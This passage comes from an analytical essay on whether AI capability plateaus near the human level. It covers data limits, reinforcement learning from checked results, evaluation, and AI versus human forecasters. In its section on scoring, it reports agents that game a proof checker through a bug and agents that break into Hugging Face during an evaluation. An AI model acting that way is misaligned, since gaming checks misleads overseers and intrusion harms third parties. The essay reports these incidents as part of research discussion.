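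Generalisation means answering a question that no single expert can answer. For example, one expert may know which town a woman was born in, and another may know which river runs through that town, but neither can name the river in her birthplace. After training on 80,000 two-step facts of the kind that a single expert did know, a model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When the model wrote down the town before answering, it got more than 60% right.

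Together these methods can take a model far beyond any one teacher, particularly in breadth, but in every case somebody already knew each piece of the answer. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", learning to do something that none of the teachers could do any part of, which is where any ceiling on imitation would be.

### The data wall and model collapse

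Developers may run out of suitable data for training larger models before getting even that far, a point known as the data wall. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that this could happen within the decade, and consider it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text.

By the usual rule, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text and therefore a hundred times the computation, so the need for text grows with the square root of computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the need for text doubles every year and rises a thousandfold in ten years, and people will not write a thousand times as much. Even if there were ten times as much text as anyone had thought, it would last only a little over three years longer.

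If a shortage of human-written text stops AI progress, there is no reason to expect it to stop near the human level. The stopping point depends on how much people have written and how efficiently models learn from it, and neither has much to do with how good the best mathematician or lawyer is.

Developers could replace human text with text written by AI. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) as evidence that if developers repeatedly train models on the models' own unfiltered output, performance levels off and can even get worse, which is known as model collapse. Rare words, facts, opinions and styles disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text, and a model writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that the word does not appear, in which case neither the successor nor any later model trained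 this way learns it.

Collapse of this kind requires developers to throw away the human text and keep whatever the model writes, and they have no reason to do either. If the original text stays in the training data, the rare word stays too. Developers can also have a model use extra computation on a problem, keep only its better answers and train the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way, using search to improve on its neural network's moves and then training the network on the improved moves. A developer who can tell good answers from bad ones can repeat this many times, and the new data will contain something the old model had not learned.

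Simulations are another source of training data. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. The supply of data could therefore grow with computing power instead of with the amount of human writing.

Developers have already moved in this direction. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often involve artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. They think the shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. That seems likely for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The shortage is a more serious problem in subjects where nobody can reliably pick out the better answers.

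### The abstraction barrier

Even unlimited text might not be enough if all of it uses concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People worked out concepts such as force and cause by observing the world, and current models learn these concepts from people. The models are very good at recombining them but may be unable to form new ones. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) also distinguishes combining parts from inventing them, since someone has to invent the parts before they can be combined.

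Lerchner's reason is philosophical. A computer manipulates symbols, and he argues that only a being with experience can connect those symbols to the physical world in the first place. But *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains that his argument is mainly directed at the idea that computers could be conscious. It needs further support to show a limit on what they can discover. A program that sorts stars by colour and brightness might find a group that no astronomer had noticed, whether or not it experiences anything. A defender of the barrier could correctly answer that astronomers had already chosen to measure colour and brightness, but most human discoveries also start from measurements that somebody else thought of.

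Genewein and colleagues support the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it limited to what people knew before Newton. It seems very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would have no calculus, law of gravity or theory of electromagnetism.

Even if this is true, it may not reveal a weakness of AI. No person who knew only pre-Newtonian science could have reached general relativity either. That took more than two centuries, many scientists and a long series of measurements. The thought experiment compares a single model that can only read with a civilisation that could also build telescopes. A fairer comparison would give many copies of the model instruments and time. Genewein and colleagues allow for something like this, since they think groups of AI systems could far exceed the human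 level even if the barrier keeps each system near it.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses an example that is harder to dismiss, Einstein's development of general relativity. Einstein was one person with roughly the same information as his colleagues, so the complaint about comparing a model with a civilisation doesn't apply. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had very few observations that called for a new theory, so induction could not have led him to it, and he could not have deduced his starting assumptions either. Zahavy accepts that a language model might work out the consequences of those assumptions, but considers it structurally incapable of coming up with them.

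Zahavy limits his conclusion to language models, however. He proposes adding models that simulate the physical world, which AI would be able to draw its assumptions from. And hardly any physicists have made a leap like Einstein's, so an AI that couldn't make one might still be better than almost all of them.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text from before 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have since built models of this kind.

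Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. As 张 describes, Hla gave the model observations that had puzzled physicists of the time, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, for which Einstein won his Nobel Prize. But the model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated old scientific prose.

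The largest such model in April 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They tested whether a model whose training text predates digital computers could learn to program. They showed their models a few Python examples, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only very simple problems, by writing one-line programs or making small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with model size.

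Later knowledge is hard to keep out of these models, because old books can have modern introductions and libraries sometimes get dates wrong. Talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure this leakage, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that correctly recalls events from after its cutoff must have seen later text. Leakage would make a model look more inventive than it is, so it can't explain why the models failed.

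Another experiment hid the names instead of the later knowledge. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, such as Einstein against Lorentz on moving bodies, and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were replaced. Even then, it got the Einstein case right every time, apparently because it recognised the formula. So the model was remembering which theory had won and could not judge the theories themselves.

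All of this fits the abstraction barrier, but it is weak evidence because the models were weak in every other way too. Levine and colleagues were still planning to build a historical model as strong as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. GPT-3 learned from modern text and made no great discoveries either. To test the barrier, researchers would need a historical model about as capable as the best models of 2026, but the data wall makes one hard to build. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which they expect to be enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Poor scans also make the text less useful. In their tests, models trained with the same amount of computation gained only 30% as much from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human transcriptions.

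### Whether the mathematics of 2026 breaks the barrier

The best models of 2026 were trained on modern science, so nobody can test whether they would rediscover it, but they can work on open problems. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan, whose orbit experiment went badly for AI, calls this real conceptual progress. According to 张, he thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than just searching through possibilities. He adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

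The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much larger achievement, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well enough to say whether it contains a new concept. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model can research open questions in history from start to finish and form its own hypotheses. Forming such hypotheses is abduction in Zahavy's sense, so the report is evidence against the claim that language models can't do abduction at all. But a hypothesis about a historical event doesn't usually need a new concept, so the report doesn't refute Lerchner's version of the barrier.

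These results show that the barrier, if it exists, is not close to the human level in mathematics. Either the models formed new concepts, in which case there is no barrier, or they used existing human concepts to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. In the second case, existing concepts are enough to solve far more than people have solved with them. The models also learned through reinforcement learning, so imitation alone does not explain the results.

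Physics and biology could differ from mathematics. A proof starts from axioms and definitions that are already written down and needs no new measurements, whereas someone looking for a new law of nature has to decide what to measure and then wait for the result. Genewein and colleagues warn that if AI needs new concepts for that work and can't form them from text, progress would depend on the speed of experiments. That would be a soft cap on some sciences, and it would apply to human scientists as well.

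## Learning from checked results

A system can also improve without a better teacher to copy if it can tell which of its attempts worked. It attempts a task many times, checks the results, trains on the successes and repeats the process from the improved version. Its developers only have to supply the check, and as long as the check stays accurate, their own skill at the task doesn't limit how good the system becomes.

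### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest example. It started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and a neural network with random settings, so the network's outputs were uninformative before training. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

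AlphaZero improves on them by searching. Before each move of a training game, it explores 800 lines of play from the current position. At every step of a line, it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result so far of lines that include the move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and c controls how much the search explores. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there, and the search uses this estimate to update Q for every move in that line. The search therefore begins with the moves the network rated most probable and shifts towards those with better average results.

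Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of only 5%. The search tries it a few times, finds that it wins a piece four moves later, and ends up putting 560 of the 800 lines, or 70%, through it. AlphaZero therefore trains the network to give the sacrifice a probability closer to 70%. It also plays the game to the end, with the same network on both sides, and adjusts the network's estimates towards the actual result. The next search starts from better guesses, so another 800 lines lead to even better moves.

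This loop uses no human games, so nothing in it depends on how well humans play. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the strongest existing program after about four hours of training on thousands of chips. Board games suit the method unusually well because the rules determine the winner correctly however strong the players are, and a system that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength.

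### The same loop with language models

Developers train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, often eight or sixteen. The program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. A popular algorithm called GRPO then gives each solution an "advantage",

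A = (r − m) / s

where r is the solution's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight solutions are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often on problems just beyond the model's ability, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. Self-play avoids this difficulty because one of two equally weak players can still win.

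*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason why success at Go may not carry over. A language model has far more options at each step than a Go program has legal moves, so a model that started from random settings would almost never find a correct proof. Developers therefore have to start from a pretrained model, whose output is shaped mostly by human text. Attempts that differ greatly from that model's usual output are usually nonsense and fail the check, so the training may keep reinforcing things the model could already write.

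### Whether the training adds ability

Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Consider an invented test with only two problems, and a model before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
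|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The training almost tripled the first-attempt score. But the untrained model could solve both problems given enough attempts, and the trained model has nearly lost the ability to solve one of them.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and problems that include images. In one experiment, 450 steps of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score on new competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its score with 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 school mathematics contest, the same base model solved 23 given enough attempts. Another trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

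Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 easier problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They also found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions, but this requires that a stronger model already exist.

If reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, the model is still subject to the ceiling on imitation, because it can do no better than its best work from pretraining. That ceiling need not be near the human level, since a model's best result in a thousand attempts could be better or worse than the best human's. Whether an ability was "already there" is also a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce the right solution given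 an astronomical number of attempts.

### Longer training and harder problems

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. ProRL, a method for much longer runs, produced a 1.5-billion-parameter model that, according to its developers, could solve problems its base model couldn't. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked this claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing thousands of attempts at most questions. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. In mathematics, the counts were 9 and 62.

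Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the first version of the ProRL model got 96% right on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts. So the training added some ability, but not much, and less in mathematics than elsewhere. The base model had already learned from the solutions of a much stronger reasoning model, which may have left less for this training to add.

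ProRL also levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (2025) reports that with further steps at 16 attempts per problem, its average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then slipped to 62.02. Raising the number of attempts to 512 ended the plateau, though the gains were small. The coding score rose by 1.48 points, twice as much as with 16 attempts. A larger batch is more likely to contain a success to learn from, which helps to explain the difference. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a batch of 16 has an 8% chance of containing a success, and a batch of 512 has a 92% chance.

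Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced much stronger evidence of new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and after this warm-up they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate suddenly rose, and it eventually solved all the problems.

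Zero successes in 12,800 attempts means the original success rate was very probably below 0.03%. Even if the training only brought out an existing ability, this would no longer imply much of a limit.

Which result researchers get seems to depend on how hard the training problems are. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models entirely on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew everything the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved the score on the first attempt but never the score with 128 attempts. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, the score with 128 attempts rose too, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems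 that were far too hard did not produce this gain.

This "edge of competence" is what self-play provides automatically. In mathematics, developers have to find it themselves, and it moves as the model improves.

### The newest experiments

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pass@k with many attempts was also an unfair measure. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has about a one in 700 trillion chance of failing 256 times in a row, so training on that problem can't meaningfully raise pass@256. It can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which makes other problems harder to solve. Ordinary training is mostly on problems like this. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the average first-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell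 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a rule that makes failed solutions less likely even without a success to compare them with. On difficult tests, the trained model's score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Their final method, which also makes some use of problems with one success, raised that score on a 2025 contest from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is only three more problems out of thirty, and on three larger tests the method roughly matched the base model. Still, the model stopped losing old abilities as it learned, which suggests the losses came from the training method.

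Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average score with 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Someone had to supply the worked solutions, so this experiment can't show that a model can get past the base model's limits by itself.

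The other side also has new evidence. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its first-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its score with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. Detecting reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity also became no easier as training went on. But a model that can already solve 94.5% of a test in 256 attempts has almost no room to show new ability, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found no gain under these conditions.

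*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after ordinary reinforcement learning, models lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems they could solve before and gained the ability to solve 5.4% that they couldn't. This is a small net loss, but the gain contradicts the claim that such training adds nothing.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts at the problem and got all of them wrong. That is a low bar, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts.

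Training that only improved reliability could still let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it will complete the proof 37% of the time. Every step was easy for the base model, but in practice it couldn't complete the proof. The developer can then train on the completed proofs and move on to longer ones.

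The evidence therefore doesn't support a cap at the level of the base model. It does suggest that ordinary training adds new ability slowly and inefficiently, and only when the problems are of the right difficulty. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs. The leading models of 2026 were far larger and trained for far longer, and it is hard to believe that their base versions would have produced the year's mathematical results in a few hundred attempts.

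### Scoring above the human level

All of this assumes that the check is accurate. Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the Evaluation Problem. Developers need a test that gives fast, detailed and accurate scores, measures general intelligence rather than a few isolated skills, and still works when no human can judge the answers. Nobody knows how to build such a test. Genewein and colleagues warn that without one, progress may stall, or systems may get better at scoring well without getting better at the task.

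In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run of ordinary mathematics training mostly taught a model to present its answers in the required format, because a correct answer in the wrong format received no reward. The model's accuracy, when marked leniently on format, rose only after 2,000 further steps, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Stronger systems find more serious flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. When honest approaches stopped working, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

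In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Neither incident suggests that AI ability was levelling off, since the agents had to be quite capable to find these flaws. But a score that a system can cheat no longer guides it towards the intended skill, and developers who trust the score may not notice that the skill has stopped improving.

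### What people can check

How much this matters depends on the task. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was a prime number. About a century later, Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Finding those factors took a great mathematician, but anyone who can multiply can check them. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found, and good tests can check many programs. On tasks like these, the human level has no special significance for training.

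For other tasks, people can check the result by waiting. A new drug works or doesn't, and a company makes money or goes bankrupt. These results remain valid however capable the system is, but they arrive slowly and are affected by luck. Genewein and colleagues suggest evaluating superhuman systems on open-ended goals like scientific progress, and they accept that the feedback would be sparse and the progress noisy. A developer can run many copies of a system at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait when a decision takes ten years to show results.

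The hardest tasks are those that people can neither do well nor check. Suppose an AI system drafts a constitution meant to keep a country free for two hundred years. Experts could compare it with existing constitutions and point out obvious mistakes. But if it were much better than anything they could write, they might not be able to tell it from one that only looked good.

On tasks of this kind, weak feedback could hold AI near the human level because the judges are human. This cap is soft, since the developer can still make progress by paying for more opinions. If each person picks the better of two answers 55% of the time, a majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 84% of the time. But as the answers get further beyond the judges' understanding, each judge's accuracy approaches 50%, and adding more judges stops helping. If the judges share a bias towards confident writing,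 their accuracy may fall below 50%, and training will then make the answers worse.

But this limit depends on what people can recognise, and they can usually recognise better work than they can produce. Plenty of readers can tell a great novel from a good one without being able to write either. Developers can also raise the limit by having AI systems help the judges, for example by pointing out a hidden flaw that a person can then confirm. Genewein and colleagues think such help could make evaluation faster and cheaper but would not solve the problem of measuring general ability. They also suggest having systems compete against each other, as AlphaZero did by playing itself. This works if the rules determine the winner, but a debate with a human judge may reward only persuasiveness.

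### Whether the skill carries over

Poor feedback on open-ended tasks would matter less if skills learned from mathematics and code carried over to those tasks. Experiments within checkable subjects show some transfer, but with clear limits. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practicing separately with rotating containers and rotating objects, it could solve some problems that combined the two. It did much worse on problems that needed a different idea, such as noticing that a ball's path would repeat forever. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

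Results on combining skills vary with the training data. In *OMEGA*, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. But in *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems with two linked parts got much better at problems with three, with an 8-billion-parameter model improving from 46% to 74%. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain the difference. Its model learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning if it had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning didn't help at all, even though the model could do each part. It seems easier for training to extend a model's existing way of combining skills than to create a new one.

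Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning also needs a starting point in a new subject. They changed the setting of their arithmetic stories but kept the underlying logic. Reinforcement learning worked in the new setting if simple examples from that setting had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data. With 0.1% it failed, although half of the reinforcement-learning problems used the new setting. This is mildly encouraging for transfer to open-ended work, since pretraining covers law, management and history in some depth, but the problems in both settings had definite answers.

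None of these experiments tests transfer from checkable to open-ended work. Such a test would be hard to design because it would need a reliable score for open-ended work, which is what was missing in the first place. The evidence from actual use is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to research open questions in history could be a result of transfer, but OpenAI may also have trained the model on similar work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) noted that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Some of these weaknesses may have disappeared since the report came out in February. But counting objects is easy to check, so a lack of feedback can't be the only reason for uneven ability.

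Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, though they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. If skills carried over completely from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, the gap should be closing, so its growth is evidence that transfer is incomplete. It isn't evidence of a ceiling, because the gap can grow while both abilities improve. For example, if scores on checkable tasks rise from 50 to 95 while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 40 to 55, the gap grows from 10 points to 40.

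Weak feedback is therefore much more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it at the human level. AI would remain near that level on a task only if several conditions held at once. Human opinion would have to be the only available score, with no useful later result to check. AI help would have to leave the judges no better at recognising good work, and skills learned on checkable tasks would have to transfer poorly. Some questions in ethics and long-term policy may meet all of these conditions. Most engineering doesn't, and neither does most work on making AI systems more efficient, where developers can measure the result.

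## Tasks that leave little room above the best humans

Even with ideal training data and a perfectly accurate score, a system cannot do better than the best possible result. In noughts and crosses, that limit is at the human level, because almost anyone can learn to play perfectly and no AI can do better than draw against a person who has done so. Chess also has a limit, since perfect play exists, but it is far above any person. Databases now list the best move for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and in one of those positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, which is more than any human player could work out.

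### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where they attribute the machine's advantage to speed. They argue that most work doesn't require fast calculation or quick reactions. In many areas they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that is unavoidable because the phenomenon is inherently random, and they believe people already perform close to that limit.

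This is why they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They have particularly in mind teams of people with simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction is imprecise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events given a 70% chance actually happen.)

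The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but argues that the best human forecasters have kept improving. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. By 2010 the pundits had been surpassed by individual superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified by scoring their predictions, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters had surpassed the individuals. The AI Futures Project adds that evolution never selected our ancestors for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be surprising if humans had reached the maximum.

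This history is good evidence that people tend to mistake the current record for the limit, but weaker evidence that the limit is far away. Sprinters have also broken the 100-metre record many times, but the improvements are now hundredths of a second, and nobody expects a time of five seconds. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

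### What limits a forecaster

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it a probability q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so better forecasting can't reduce it. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability.

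Suppose every event in a contest has a true chance of 80%. The lowest expected squared error a forecaster can achieve is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A forecaster who always says 70%, or always says 90%, is off by 10 percentage points and has an expected squared error of 0.17. The gap between a perfect forecaster and a mediocre one is only 0.01, so the task appears to leave almost no room for improvement.

Now suppose someone finds information that splits the events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the best expected score becomes the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.138. Even a forecaster with this information who is off by 10 points on every question expects about 0.148, which is better than the best expected score without it.

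The floor on forecasting error therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. Much of what looks like randomness is missing information, although Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to the randomness of the event itself. Before a central bank announces its interest rate, outsiders may put a 90% chance on a decision that the people who made it already know.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a standard way of separating these effects, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in 1973:

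Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall average, here 0.16. Resolution is the improvement from telling likely events from unlikely ones, here about 0.022. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.01 for a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points. A very good human forecaster may have almost no calibration penalty left to remove, but we have no similar reason to think they have found all the useful information.

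A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If only 1% of the events in a contest happen, someone who predicts 1% every time scores about 0.01 without knowing anything about any of them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares their scores with the score from predicting the average rate for every question.

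### AI against the best forecasters

In 2024, superforecasters had a clear lead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test. They scored 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 or worse for the best language models. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had passed the public but still trailed superforecasters, 0.101 to 0.081. Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, because the questions and the method of adjusting for difficulty changed. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of AI progress.

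In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions taken from prediction markets, it ranked slightly above the median superforecaster, which no AI system had done before.

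Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how the same people would do on 2026 questions. They also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

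Its other criticism is about copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives systems the current price, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line* (2026), a writer called Dominus checked whether any forecaster had improved on those prices. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 scored worse than the price. None did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 forecasters would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

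This could mean that the market price is already about as accurate as a forecast can be, leaving the best people and the best machines little room to improve. But a forecaster who mostly repeats the price will score about the same as the market even if better forecasts are possible, so results on these questions are weak evidence of how much room is left.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a better test, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions in the same period. It compares a team of Pros, people with excellent records on the site, with a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero would mean a tie:

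| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither season of 2026. The spring test was fairly large, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. In the summer, the Pros' lead was so small that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

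The best individual forecasters in that season were still human. Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, humans took the first two places in the spring, and forecasters on the site gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. A bot won the summer contest (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). But luck plays a large part in winning a single contest of about fifty questions, and probably in the Pros' top four places too.

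### Whether forecasting has reached its floor

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched the best human forecasters but not clearly passed them. Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, admits in his post that he has never found a decisive refutation of the prediction. He calls forecasting a great test case, and thinks that if AI stops improving at the level of top humans, there may be something special about that level. He expects the answer to be clear within two years.

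We can't settle this yet from the Metaculus scores. The bots' score rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then by only one point from spring to summer. The bots could have reached a limit, but the slowdown could also be noise in two measurements taken a few months apart. Wilson finds that the one-point change was too small to distinguish from chance.

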